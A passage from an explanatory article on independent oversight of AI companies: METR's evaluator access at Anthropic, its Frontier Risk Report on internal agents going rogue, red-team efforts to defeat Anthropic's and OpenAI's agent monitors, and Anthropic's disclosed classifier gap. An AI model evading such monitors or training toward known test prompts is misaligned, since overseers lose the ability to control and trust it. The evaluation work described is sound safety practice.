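Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents, and thinks something will go unreviewed. They surely cannot read everything, but they can choose what to read, which is better than letting the company choose.

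It is unclear how much more the public will learn. The November assessment was separate from this programme and followed its own redaction rules. If Anthropic interprets "model architecture details" broadly, it could still remove some of the same kind of evidence. METR also lacks the legal authority of a bank examiner. Anthropic invited it in and could presumably ask it to leave.

Other companies have accepted a less intrusive version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published that May, examines the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might go rogue. METR tested internal models, could read their chains of thought, and reviewed non-public evidence about how the companies control their agents. It then wrote a private report for each company. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces a statement in which METR says the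 companies could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. Except where noted in the report, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

The pilot is good evidence that competing companies can all go through this kind of review, and that a public report can be useful without heavy redaction. It provides little evidence about unwilling companies, because all four took part by choice. A company that expected a bad result could have declined.

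METR has also tested companies' safeguards by attacking them, which relies less on the companies' own accounts. In March 2026 it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI and reported similar results in October.

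Outside reviews may become less voluntary. OpenAI has promised to bring in outside evaluators, as Anthropic has, and six companies, including Nvidia and xAI, have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes evaluator access as becoming a legal obligation, citing SB 315, a new Illinois law. It also describes a pilot that limited what the developer could see. An evaluator tested Google's AI without showing Google the test prompts, which keeps a developer from training its model to answer them.

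### A failure that Anthropic reported itself

In the August 2026 report, Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers it uses to block misuse, which it had not noticed earlier. This disclosure did not come from METR's reviews. Anthropic then raised its past rating of the risk that its models could help someone make known types of chemical or biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

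METR was not well placed to find this gap. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to the August report, lists the report's three subjects as misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR's published reviews cover only the first two. Outsiders might never have learned of the problem if Anthropic had not disclosed it.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he found the report moderately reassuring overall because Anthropic had volunteered so much alarming information, provided it was not silently omitting the worst. The classifier gap suggests a further condition, since a company can only report failures it knows about. For eleven months, Anthropic could have honestly but wrongly told anyone who asked that its filters were working as intended. Outside testers who regularly sent the models prohibited requests might have found the gap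 sooner, if their requests passed through the part of the system where the filters were missing.
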